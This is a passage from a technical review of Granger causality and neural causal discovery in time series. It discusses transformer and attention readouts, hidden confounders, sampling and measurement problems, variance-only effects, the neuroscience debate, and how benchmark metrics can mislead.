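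Their version computes this as the input times a modified gradient. They average the absolute values over the data and use the result as a stand-in for the average squared derivative. The two measures can rank inputs differently. Suppose x and z are both standard Gaussian and the forecast is 0.4x² + 0.9z. The average squared derivative is 0.64 for x and 0.81 for z. With ordinary gradients, the average absolute value of input times gradient is 0.80 for x and about 0.72 for z, which reverses the order. The difference doesn't matter for telling zero scores from positive ones, but it can matter when an analyst keeps only the highest scores.

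An estimated score is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose which scores to keep. Wang and colleagues mostly use a top-k rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring inputs for each series. To set k, the analyst has to guess how many causes each series has. In most of their simulations, each series had three causes on average, and the published error counts imply that they kept three inputs per series.

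A wrong guess for k, the number of inputs kept per series, can produce many false links. Their basic dataset has ten series and about 27 true links. Even if the network ranked every true link above every false one, keeping five inputs per series would produce 50 links, of which at least 23 would be false. Their alternative rule, which keeps any input with more than an equal share of the total score, worked about as well as top-k for small problems but reported more false links when the window of past data was long.

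### Results by type of data

The simulations had between 50,000 and a million time steps. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real (precision) and the share of real links found (recall). A perfect score is 1. PCMCI tests whether two series are still related after accounting for other likely causes. DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM fit linear models.

| Data | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM |
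|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, S-shaped curves | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear, noise mixed into the function | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Linear, links change once, 1 million steps | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
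| Linear, links change nine times, 1 million steps | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The transformer did well on linear data and usually had the highest score on harder data, though that score was often low. It also improved with more data. On data where the links changed once during the recording, its F1 rose from 0.62 with 50,000 steps to 0.79 with a million, a length few real datasets reach.

The comparison with PCMCI is uneven, because top-k selection gave the transformer roughly the right number of links, while PCMCI was not given this number. On linear data with 100 series, PCMCI found every true link but also about 2,500 false ones. Its F1 might have been much higher if it had also kept only the three strongest links for each series. Comparing how the methods rank links, for example by AUROC, would have avoided this problem.

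The same rule makes the results for hidden variables harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues added unrecorded variables to the linear simulation, and the transformer's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.60. They concluded that the transformer tends to learn false links when variables are hidden. The last column of the table is calculated from their precision and error counts.

| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1 | True links between recorded series |
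|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | about 27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | about 23 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | about 20 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 | about 13 |

The transformer found every true link in every case. Hiding some of the causes reduced the number of true links, but the rule still reported about 30 links each time. With only 13 true links, at least 17 of the 30 had to be false. No ranking could have scored better under this rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden variables misled the network. DYNOTEARS, which can report fewer links, still had an F1 of 0.93 with ten hidden variables.

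Wang and colleagues also passed the transformer's links to a version of PCMCI designed for hidden variables, which raised accuracy substantially. Some of this improvement may have come simply from removing the surplus links.

They checked the readout by shifting each input by one standard deviation and measuring how much the forecast changed. The forecast changes correlated strongly with the relevance scores, especially on linear data. This is good evidence that the scores describe how much the model depends on each input, but it is not separate evidence about the structure that generated the data, since both measurements come from the same network.

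A test on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic generated data, gave less support to the idea that forecasting alone is enough. For these smaller datasets, Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with one attention head and added a penalty on its gradients. They compared it with the joint network from *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, which also penalizes derivatives, and with a simple two-layer network read out the same way as the transformer.

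| AUROC on CausalTime | Transformer | Two-layer network | Jacobian regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.866 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Traffic | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.729 |
| Medical | 0.724 | 0.872 | 0.754 |

The transformer was never the best of the three. Wang and colleagues think that simpler networks learn more efficiently when data are limited.

They also tried Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series, on three linear datasets it had not been trained on. Its forecasts were good but not perfect, and the links were less accurate than they had hoped. Fine-tuning it on the new data improved both. Giving each series its own label, even a random one, also helped, because the pretrained model could not distinguish the series well.

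### From the true distribution to a trained network

The theorem concerns the derivatives of the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. A network's forecasts can be very close to the best possible while its derivatives are far off. Suppose a network adds 0.01 sin(100z) to its forecast, where z is an irrelevant series with variance 1. This raises the squared error by 0.00005. But the derivative of the added term is cos(100z), whose average square is 0.5, about three times the average squared derivative of 0.16 for x, the real cause in the autoregression. Trained networks are usually smoother than this, but low forecast error alone doesn't guarantee smoothness.

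Derivatives are also undetermined in directions where the data never vary, as with the redundant series a and b in the previous section. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the inputs can vary separately. It also requires noise in the outcome, so it doesn't strictly cover Lorenz-96 data generated without noise.

Nearly redundant inputs satisfy the theorem's conditions but still cause problems in practice. Suppose b equals 0.5a plus noise with variance 0.0001, and only a drives the target, with a coefficient of 1. The correct forecast is a. The forecast 0.5a + b has a squared error only 0.0001 higher, but its derivatives make b look like the stronger cause. It takes a lot of data to distinguish the two forecasts.

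With limited data, leaving out a real cause can improve the forecast. If a cause has a coefficient of 0.05, and both the cause and the noise have variance 1, omitting the cause from a linear forecast adds 0.0025 to the squared error. Including it means estimating one more coefficient from n observations, which adds about 1/n. With fewer than about 400 observations, the forecast is therefore better on average without the cause. *Causal Local States* (2026) makes the same general point, that direct causes are the best inputs in principle but may not be with finite data, partly because some links matter far more to the forecast than others.

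Having to compress its inputs may also lead a network to neglect causes. Liu (2026) proved in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* that, for a simple type of compression, the most predictable summary of a system can mainly track the system's surroundings, and that a larger network doesn't solve this.

In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) tested and rejected a similar idea. In their early experiments, a recurrent-style network called Mamba seemed to learn Granger-causal links from forecasting alone. They read the links by multiplying the network's input and output weight matrices and taking absolute values.

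In further tests, a purely linear network of the same size did as well as Mamba or better on every synthetic dataset. On Lorenz-96 data with ten variables, Mamba's average AUROC was 0.722, compared with 0.979 for ordinary pairwise Granger causality and 0.986 for PCMCI. About 60% of the large advantage Mamba had seemed to gain from added intervention data came from having more data, and the rest of the effect also appeared with pairwise Granger causality.

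These results are strong evidence against this readout, but weaker evidence against the theorem. The product of the two weight tables describes a linear network completely, but it leaves out everything Mamba does between those tables. Lade and colleagues also found that, in 48 comparisons, the version of their network that receives several lags never forecast better than the best tuned linear method, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a network that forecasts poorly.

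### Attention weights as a readout

Some methods infer causal links from attention weights instead. One is the Temporal Causal Discovery Framework (TCDF), a convolutional network with attention. After training it to forecast, an analyst uses its attention weights and convolution-filter weights to identify links. In Wang and colleagues' basic linear test, every link TCDF reported was real, but it found only 47% of the true links.

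Kong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CausalFormer*, object that such methods examine only some parts of the network. The first section described this limitation for attention weights, and Wang and colleagues found evidence of it. In their four-layer transformers, attention weights revealed little about the true links, even though relevance scores from the same kind of network recovered them. In their one-layer transformers, attention was much more accurate and agreed better with the relevance scores.

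This makes sense because, in the first layer, each position still represents one value of one series. By the fourth layer, each position contains information from many others, so a large attention weight on it doesn't identify a particular input.

CausalFormer keeps the series separate for longer, using a different convolution filter for each pair of source and target series. The values its attention combines stay in time order. After training it to forecast, Kong and colleagues propagate relevance back from the output through the whole network to the attention weights and filters. They combine this relevance with gradients, use clustering to separate likely links from the rest, and take the delays from the filters. They report that it outperforms existing methods on synthetic, simulated and real data.

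Clustering removes the need to fix the number of causes for each series in advance. CausalFormer also predicts each series using the other series' values from the same time step, so that it can detect effects that take less time than the interval between measurements. But time order can't show the direction of these effects. If two series move together within a time step, each can help predict the other, whichever one is the cause.

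### How training can write links into attention

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that, in one setting, training puts the correct links into attention weights. The setting uses sequences of symbols in which each position depends on at most one earlier position, called its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the rule that determines a symbol from its parent's symbol changes from one sequence to the next. The network has to predict the symbol that follows the last one.

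Suppose each position's parent is the position just before it, and a sequence contains A followed by B, later contains A followed by C, and ends with A. The best guess from this sequence is that B and C are equally likely to come next. A transformer with two layers of attention can compute this. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second, the last position, which holds A, attends to every position whose parent also holds A and averages the symbols at those positions.

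Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution. In the first stage of training, attention from one position to another grows faster the more information their symbols carry about each other. A parent's symbol carries more information than a more distant ancestor's. For example, if there are two possible symbols and each position matches its parent 90% of the time, it matches its grandparent only 82% of the time. Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest, and by the end of the stage, a position with a parent attends almost entirely to it.

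A position without a parent still has to attend to something, because attention weights add up to one. In the trained network, it spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier positions. An analyst who kept the largest weight for every position would report false links.

The proof covers a simplified transformer in which most weights are fixed, and it assumes unlimited data. It also requires each position to have only one parent, so that the strongest pairwise relationship identifies that parent. For positions with several parents, Nichani and colleagues constructed a network that uses a separate attention head for each one. Training found this solution in their experiments, but they haven't proved that it will. Learning the links also helps prediction greatly in this task, because the rule changes with every sequence and the network can't infer it without knowing which positions to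 pair.

Forecasting can teach a network more about causes if its training data include interventions. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer to predict the next token in data about linear causal systems. It learned to answer counterfactual questions (what would have happened if something had been different), even about systems for which its training data contained interventions but no counterfactual examples. A forecaster trained only on recordings of an economy or a brain lacks this advantage.

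## When does a good forecaster point to the wrong causes?

The theorem in the previous section links a forecast's derivatives to causes only if its four assumptions hold. If any of them fails, the inputs a network depends on may not be the causes, even if the network forecasts as well as its data allow and an analyst explains it correctly.

### A hidden common cause

Let u be an unrecorded white-noise series with variance 1 that drives two recorded series after different delays:

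xₜ = uₜ₋₁ + aₜ and yₜ = uₜ₋₂ + bₜ

where a and b are independent white noise, also with variance 1. This is the first section's barometer example in general form, with x as the barometer and y as the weather. Neither affects the other, but xₜ₋₁ contains uₜ₋₂, which is about to appear in yₜ, so x Granger-causes y with the same measure as before, about 0.29. In the other direction the measure is zero, because u reaches x first. The result looks just like a one-way influence from x to y.

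A network trained on these series will learn to use x, and the methods in earlier sections will correctly show that it does. The derivative of its forecast with respect to x is 0.5. Setting x to zero raises the error variance from 1.5 to 2, and shuffling x raises it to 2.5. These results accurately describe how the network uses x, but not how x affects y in the world, because changing x by hand would not change y.

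More data or a better network would not help. Suppose instead that x is white noise with variance 2 and drives y, with yₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ plus noise of variance 1.5. If all the noise is Gaussian, this system produces data with exactly the same distribution as the one with the hidden cause, so no analysis of x and y alone can tell the two systems apart.

An experiment can distinguish whether x drives y or a hidden cause u drives both. Suppose someone sets x at random, keeping its variance at 2. If x drives y, the error variance of the old forecast stays at 1.5. If u drives both, it rises to 2.5, which is worse than always forecasting zero. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) builds on this idea by using the differences that interventions create in the data to find links despite hidden causes.

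Recording u also removes the false link, but only if the recording is accurate. The table shows the measure from x to y when the forecaster also receives a noisy recording of u.

| Noise variance in the recording of u | Measure from x to y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.257 |
| u not recorded | 0.288 |

*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) describes another approach, which is to model the hidden process and look for links between its states instead of between the recordings. This requires enough data to determine the hidden equations, and here x and y alone are not enough.

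### When prediction and intervention agree

A Granger link from x to y does mean that changing x would change y if a condition called conditional exogeneity holds. In *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, White and Lu (2010) proved that Granger causality then coincides with structural causality, which is causality in the equations that generate the data. In its simplest form, the condition requires the past of the recorded series to be independent of the unrecorded influences on y, once some chosen covariates are known.

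In the example above, the unrecorded influences on yₜ are uₜ₋₂ and bₜ. The condition fails because xₜ₋₁ contains uₜ₋₂. Adding u as a covariate leaves only bₜ unrecorded, so the condition holds. Hidden influences that affect only y, like b, don't violate the condition.

White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, recommend choosing covariates that are proxies for the unrecorded influences. These can include values from later time steps, but past values of the recorded series must not affect them. The covariates improve the forecast, but their coefficients have no causal meaning. If a network uses both covariates and possible causes as inputs, an explanation of it would therefore need to treat the two differently, even if their scores are equally high.

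White and Pettenuzzo also state that if x Granger-causes y but does not structurally cause it, conditional exogeneity has failed. So an analyst who already knows that moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather can take a Granger link from the barometer to the weather as evidence of a hidden common cause.

Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, instead use interventions to define the effect of x on y, as the average value of y some steps after someone sets x. The recorded series are enough to calculate this effect if, given their history, the future of y has the same distribution whether x took its latest value naturally or someone set x to that value. The hidden-cause example does not meet this condition, because a high x suggests that u was high only when x took that value naturally.

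For linear Gaussian series that pass, the effect of setting x is x's coefficient in the best forecast times the chosen value. In the first section's autoregression, yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.4xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, setting x to 1 raises y above its average by 0.4 after one step and by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 after two. The Granger measure does not give this effect, because it depends on the noise as well as the coefficients.

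*Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects these results to the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. None of these results lets an analyst confirm the conditions from the recorded series alone, because the two systems above have identical data and only one of them meets the conditions.

### Sampling slower than the process

A wrong graph can appear even if every relevant series is recorded. Suppose x drives z and z drives y, each with a delay of one minute:

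zₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ and yₜ = zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where x, w and e are white noise with variance 1. If someone records all three series every two minutes, the value of z that drives y always falls between two recordings. The value of x from two minutes earlier is in the data, and it lowers the error variance for y from 3 to 2. So x appears to cause y directly, with a measure of 0.41, and z appears unrelated to both.

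Slow sampling can also reverse the sign of a link. Suppose x in the first section's autoregression follows xₜ = −0.9xₜ₋₁ plus noise. Raising x by 1 raises y by 0.4 at the next step. After two steps, the effect on y is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.16, because the increase in x also lowers the next x by 0.9. Someone who records every second step would conclude that x lowers y. That is correct for the effect after two steps but wrong for the direct influence.

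The remedy is to sample faster than the process changes, but the instrument may be too slow. Eichler and Didelez remark that a graph with a separate node for every time point depends on the sampling frequency, which researchers often choose arbitrarily.

### Effects within one time step

If an effect takes an hour to appear and the data are daily, cause and effect fall in the same time step. For example, let yₜ = xₜ + bₜ, where x and b are white noise with variance 1. The past of x doesn't help forecast y, so the Granger measure from x to y is zero and the analyst misses a strong influence.

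Giving the forecaster today's x as well would lower the error variance for y from 2 to 1, and giving it today's y would lower the error variance for x from 1 to 0.5. Both variances fall by half, so we can't tell from this comparison which variable affects the other.

Effects within a single time step can also create false direct links. If yesterday's w drives today's x, and today's x drives today's y, then yesterday's w improves the forecast of y even when the forecaster has the entire past of x. Wang and colleagues suggest passing their transformer's links, along with every possible same-step link, to PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI that also handles same-step effects. VAR-LiNGAM can find the direction of these effects from asymmetries in the noise, but only if the noise is not Gaussian.

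### Measurement noise

Noise in the recording of a cause can make its effect appear to cause it. Let xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ plus noise, scaled so that x has variance 1, and let yₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where e is white noise with variance 1. With perfect recordings, the measure is 0.36 from x to y and zero from y to x. Adding white noise with variance 1 to the recording of x changes these to 0.13 and 0.02, so the true link looks weaker and a false link appears from y to x. The false link appears because the past of y provides a second noisy reading of x, which improves the prediction of x.

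Noise in the recording of an intermediate variable also makes conditioning on it less effective at ruling out indirect links. In the first section's chain, where x drives z and z drives y, the measure from x to y was 0.120 without conditioning on z and zero with it. Adding noise with variance 1 to the recording of z raises the second value to 0.027. With 1,000 observations, a test would probably give a false positive for a direct link from x to y.

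A state-space model has one set of equations for the underlying process and another for how the instrument records it. Elvira's approach of looking for links between the underlying states therefore addresses measurement noise as well as hidden causes, if the data contain enough information to separate the two sets of equations.

### Trends and changing regimes

Two unrelated series can help forecast each other if both have a trend. Suppose x and y rise by the same amount each step, with independent noise of variance 1 around their trends. Over a long recording, the best forecast of y from its last value alone is that value plus the usual rise. Its error variance is 2, because both the last value and the next one contain noise. Averaging the last values of x and y gives a better estimate of how far the trends have risen, which lowers the error variance to 1.5. The measure is again 0.29, with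 time as the hidden common cause.

Giving the forecaster the date as an input removes this false link, as does forecasting the changes in both series instead of their levels. Other shared changes over time need their own corrections. For example, a stimulus may make many neurons fire faster at once. *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations* (Casile, Faghih and Brown, 2021) adapts Granger analysis to recordings of neural firing with such outside influences and with responses that vary from trial to trial.

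When the links between variables change during a recording, a single model averages over them. If the coefficient of x is 0.4 in the first half and −0.4 in the second, the best fixed linear forecast gives x a coefficient of zero, although the Granger causality measure is 0.148 within each half. Fitting the halves separately reveals the link but leaves less data for each fit.

People who act on a forecast can change the regime themselves. Suppose a central bank sets this month's interest rate, z, to 0.6 times last month's inflation, x, and spending follows yₜ = 0.4xₜ₋₁ − 0.5zₜ plus noise. A forecaster that receives past inflation learns a coefficient of 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. If the bank changes its rule from 0.6 to 0.2, the correct coefficient becomes 0.3, and the old forecaster is wrong. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. White and Pettenuzzo show that, in their linear system,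 the equation for y still holds after every such change only if y doesn't respond to the policy setting within the same period.

### Too short a lag window

A forecaster that receives only the last five steps can't use a cause that acts after ten, and it may use another series in its place. In the hidden-cause example, this happens even if u is recorded perfectly, when the forecaster receives only one lag of each series. yₜ depends on uₜ₋₂, but the forecaster receives only uₜ₋₁. Of its inputs, only xₜ₋₁ contains information about uₜ₋₂, so the measure from x to y is 0.29, the same as if u had not been recorded.

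Wang and colleagues recommend a long window to reduce this risk, but a longer window also gives the network more inputs to choose from. With ten series, going from 5 to 50 lags raises the number of inputs from 50 to 500, which makes chance links more likely unless the amount of data or the penalty on unnecessary inputs also increases.

### Effects that cancel

In the first section's chain, x affects y through z by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose x also has a direct effect of −0.4 on y after two steps:

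yₜ = 0.5zₜ₋₁ − 0.4xₜ₋₂ + eₜ

The two effects cancel, so the pairwise measure from x to y is zero. This is correct in one sense, because setting x by hand would not change y on average. Adding z to both models raises the measure to 0.093 and reveals the direct link, which an analyst who hasn't recorded z will miss.

A hidden common cause can also conceal a real effect. Suppose the series from the beginning of this section follow yₜ = uₜ₋₂ − 0.5xₜ₋₁ + bₜ. The hidden cause makes y tend to rise by 0.5 for each unit of x, and the real effect lowers it by the same amount. The past of x then does not help forecast y, even though raising x by 2 would lower y by 1. A zero Granger measure therefore does not prove that an intervention would have no effect.

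Wang and colleagues point out that exact cancellation almost never happens by chance in linear Gaussian systems, because it requires coefficients that match perfectly. But some systems are designed so that effects cancel. A good thermostat runs the heating just enough to offset the cold outside, so the outdoor temperature hardly predicts the temperature indoors. The fault-tolerant brain circuits that Srinivasan and Stevens discuss may be another example.

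Near cancellation also hides links in practice because, as explained in the previous section, a forecaster with limited data can predict more accurately without a very weak cause.

### Effects on the spread

Let yₜ = xₜ₋₁eₜ, where x and e are independent white noise with variance 1. As in the previous section's example, the cause changes only the variance. The mean of yₜ is zero whatever xₜ₋₁ is, so the usual measure of Granger causality from x to y is zero. But the standard deviation of yₜ is 3 when xₜ₋₁ is 3, and 0.1 when xₜ₋₁ is 0.1.

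Econometricians distinguish causality in mean from causality in variance. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) notes that the second can occur without the first in GARCH models, which describe how volatility in financial markets changes over time. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) gives a biological example from zebrafish embryos, where changes in one protein alter how much the level of retinoic acid fluctuates but not its average. Most of the networks in the previous two sections were trained to minimize squared error, so training did not push them to use a cause that affects only the variance.

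Mask2Cause is a transformer that forecasts both the mean and the variance. It turns the recent history of each series into one vector, so each position in the transformer stands for a series instead of a moment in time. All layers and attention heads share one table of gates between 0 and 1, which controls which series can attend to which. A gate near 0 almost blocks the link, and a penalty on the gates discourages unnecessary links. After training, the gates are used as the scores.

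For each forecast with mean μ and variance σ², the loss is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

If the error is 3, predicting a variance of 9 gives a loss of 1.60, while predicting a variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5. If the error is only 0.1, the same predictions give losses of 1.10 and 0.005. The network can therefore lower its average loss by predicting when its errors will be large. For yₜ = xₜ₋₁eₜ, knowing x lowers the best possible average loss by about 0.64.

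Muhammad and colleagues proved that withholding a series raises the best possible value of this loss exactly when the series affects the mean or the variance. This holds even if the data are not Gaussian. The best squared error rises only if the series affects the mean.

The tests used simulated systems with 27 links between series, some of which affected only the variance. The second column of the table shows the AUROC of a method that perfectly ranks the links that affect the mean and guesses the rest. RHINO, an earlier network, also models noise that depends on the past.

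| Links that affect only the variance | Perfect on the mean, guessing the rest | Mask2Cause, squared error | Mask2Cause, loss above | RHINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 27 | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| 20 of 27 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| 27 of 27 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The comparison between the two versions of Mask2Cause is convincing because only the forecasting target and the loss differ. The near-perfect scores are less informative about real data, because the simulated noise is Gaussian, which matches the loss's assumption. Muhammad and colleagues warn that extreme outliers can inflate the predicted variance and produce false links, and they suggest a heavier-tailed loss for such data. For short recordings, they recommend ordinary squared error, because also estimating the variance can make training unstable.

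Predicting the variance doesn't protect against a hidden common cause. When Muhammad and colleagues added a hidden series that drove four of the ten recorded ones, the AUROC on linear data fell from 1.00 to about 0.80. Nonexistent links among those four series scored 10% to 22% higher than other nonexistent links. On Lorenz-96 data, the difference was only about 1%, perhaps because the nonlinear dynamics obscure the hidden series' signal.

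In another test, a link that was active only in the second half of a recording scored 82% to 95% as high as links that were always active, so the resulting graph roughly combined both halves. Such a graph is acceptable for listing candidate links, but not for finding which links are active now.

### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often split the Granger measure by frequency to study brain rhythms. Stokes and Purdon argued in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis* (2017) that the measure is hard to apply and interpret in neuroscience. They objected both to how the measure is estimated and to what it is taken to mean.

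The first problem comes from fitting the full and reduced models separately. If a system follows an autoregression with three lags, removing one series usually leaves a process that no finite number of lags describes exactly. A reduced model with few lags is then wrong, and one with many lags has more coefficients to estimate from the same data. Stokes and Purdon showed in simulations that the resulting measures can be badly biased or vary widely between samples.

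Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, replied that earlier methods had already solved this problem by fitting only the full model and calculating the reduced one from it. They simulated one of Stokes and Purdon's examples 10,000 times, with 500 observations each, and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, also repeated the simulations with an updated method and found that it reduced or solved the problems.

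Stokes and Purdon accepted this in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.* (2017), but added that many analysts still fit the full and reduced models separately. Retraining a neural network without one series also fits them separately, and for a nonlinear network the reduced model generally can't be derived from the full one by a formula.

The objection about meaning is that the measure does not depend on the dynamics of the receiving series. In the first section's autoregression, the measure from x to y is 0.148 whatever coefficient y has on its own past. Yet a one-unit pulse in x raises y by a total of 0.8 over all later steps if that coefficient is 0.5, and by 8 if it is 0.95. Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious flaw because neuroscientists usually want to explain the activity they observe in the receiving region, such as a rhythm at a particular frequency.

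Barnett and colleagues agree that the measure has this property, which they and others had described years earlier, but they don't consider it a flaw. They say Granger causality measures the flow of information between series, not the physical mechanism. They point to dynamic causal modelling for studying mechanisms, since it compares a few explicit models of a brain circuit. Stokes and Purdon reply that people who need to make sense of their data will tend to interpret information flow as mechanism anyway. Faes and colleagues partly blame the word "causality" for the confusion.

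Barnett and colleagues were right about estimation. In the dispute over what the measure means, both sides agree about the mathematics but differ over what neuroscientists want to know. The measure quantifies how much the past of x adds to a forecast of y, but doesn't explain why y behaves as it does. The single-fit method also doesn't remove the false links described above. In the example with measurement noise, it would correctly estimate a value of 0.02 from y to x, because that is the true value for the recorded series, even though the link is false. Barnett and colleagues themselves list noise, sampling rates, stationarity and outside influences among the remaining challenges.

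## How often are the recovered structures right when the answer is known?

Checking a recovered graph requires the true graph, which nobody has for an economy, a climate or a brain, so most tests use simulated data. Several methods score close to perfect on these tests, but a high-scoring graph can still contain many false links, and some simulations make the graph easier to recover than it would be in the real systems they represent.

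### Where the true graphs come from

In a simulated autoregression, the researcher picks the coefficients, and every nonzero coefficient is a true link. The true structure is therefore known exactly, but only for linear systems.

For Lorenz-96, the true links come from equations that describe change at an instant, but the data are sampled at intervals. Between two samples, an influence can travel through one neighbour to the next, so a variable may slightly improve the forecast of another whose equation doesn't include it. Short sampling intervals keep this effect small.

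According to Muhammad and colleagues, DREAM3 takes its patterns of links from parts of experimentally derived gene maps for *E. coli* and yeast, but a simulator generates the gene activity from differential equations. The graph is therefore exact for the simulated series, even if the biological maps contain errors. NetSim is a fixed set of simulated brain scans, whose links are also known from the simulation.

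CausalTime fits neural networks to real recordings of air quality, traffic and hospital patients, then generates new series from the networks, allowing only chosen links. For air quality, these connect monitoring stations within 40 kilometres of each other. The graph of these links describes the generator, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that pollution travels this way. The generator also has a residual term, which keeps the series realistic but doesn't count towards the true graph.

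More generally, Ferdous and Gani (2026) point out in *Composable Causality* that simulators tend to resemble the models that were popular when the simulators were written, which may favour those models in the tests.

The benchmark *CausalDynamics* (2025) covers a large collection of dynamical systems, and *CausalRivers* (2025) uses real-world river time series. Rivers are a promising source of known causal links because a map shows which measuring stations are upstream of others. But rain falling on two rivers at once can act as a hidden common cause.

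For some questions, no benchmark based on real data exists. Muhammad and colleagues looked for a real dataset with known links that affect only the variance, and found none. Finance has indices of how volatility spreads between markets, but these are estimates, so scoring a method against them would only measure how closely two estimators agree.

### A high AUROC and a poor graph

A method can have a high AUROC even when half of the links it reports are false. Suppose 10 of 100 possible links are real, and a method reports 9 of them along with 9 false ones. It has found 90% of the real links and wrongly reported 10% of the 90 absent ones. If it performs similarly at other thresholds, its AUROC is about 0.90.

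The graph also scores poorly on structural Hamming distance, which is the number of links that must be added, removed or reversed to get the true graph. Its distance is 10, from one missed link and nine false ones. An empty graph would score the same, because it would miss all ten true links.

The problem grows as true links become rarer. With 100 true links among 9,900 candidates, the same two rates would give 90 true links and 980 false ones, so only 8% of the reported links would be true. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more sensitive to this because false links directly lower precision.

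Bi and colleagues reported both scores when they tested UnCLe. These are some of their results on Lorenz-96 data with 100 variables and 500 time steps, where guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.03:

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise linear Granger test | 0.798 | 0.142 |
| PCMCI | 0.712 | 0.084 |
| GVAR | 0.558 | 0.040 |
| JRNGC | 0.612 | 0.018 |
| cMLP | 0.814 | 0.465 |
| TCDF | 0.885 | 0.370 |
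| CUTS+ | 0.863 | 0.247 |
| UnCLe, shuffling | 0.922 | 0.636 |

The pairwise linear test and the cMLP have almost the same AUROC, but the cMLP ranks far more true links near the top. TCDF scores higher than the cMLP on one measure and lower on the other.

AUPRC can also be misleadingly high. As a control, Bi and colleagues scored the links without disturbing any series, so every link got a score of zero. The AUROC was 0.5, as it should be for a method with no information, but the accuracy was 0.85 and the AUPRC was 0.575. About 15% of the candidate links were real, so reporting no links is 85% accurate. The AUPRC of 0.575 is the average of 1 and 0.15, which suggests the software drew a straight line between those two precisions.

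A method with a good AUROC can still produce a graph with many errors. On CausalTime's air-quality data, Mask2Cause had an AUROC of 0.898. Muhammad and colleagues then set the threshold so that the graph had the correct number of links, which their figures imply was about 355. Roughly 94 of the reported links were false, and as many true links were missing. Someone with real data couldn't set the threshold this way, because they wouldn't know the correct number of links.

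### Comparisons between methods

Most published comparisons come from teams testing their own methods. Ferdous and Gani instead built a toolkit for generating test data and ran eight existing methods on the data. They used nine graphs with four, six or eight series and about as many links as series. Some links acted within a single time step and others after a delay. For each type of data, they generated ten recordings per graph, each with 1,000 time steps.

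The table leaves out a method that looks only for links within a time step, and a variant of VAR-LiNGAM for missing data. CUTS+ is a neural Granger method designed to handle missing values.

| Method | True links found, linear data | Reported links that were false, linear data | Reported links that were false, nonlinear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| PCMCI, Gaussian-process test (four series only) | 67% | 5% | 7% |
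| PCMCI, linear test | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 80% | 27% | 25% |
| CUTS+ | 87% | 36% | 27% |
| Pairwise Granger test | 65% | 67% | 67% |

For a graph with six true links, the pairwise Granger test would typically find about four of them and report eight false ones. Ferdous and Gani explain that the test can't tell a direct link from one that runs through another series. The linear version of PCMCI, which takes other series into account, found the same share of true links but reported far fewer false ones, which supports this explanation. We can therefore infer little about conditional Granger causality from the 67%.

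DYNOTEARS did so well partly because the simulation suited it. Every true coefficient was at least 0.3 in size, and the method discarded anything below 0.1. Links in real systems can be much weaker. Ferdous and Gani also tuned the methods' settings against the true graph, using separate recordings from the same systems, and warn that this makes the results optimistic.

The nonlinear data were also fairly easy for linear methods, so the main test gave a neural network little chance to benefit from its flexibility. The simulator replaced each value with the square root of its absolute value and kept the sign, so a larger input still gave a larger output. When Ferdous and Gani instead used a sine function, which rises and falls, DYNOTEARS's F1 score dropped from 0.99 to 0.88.

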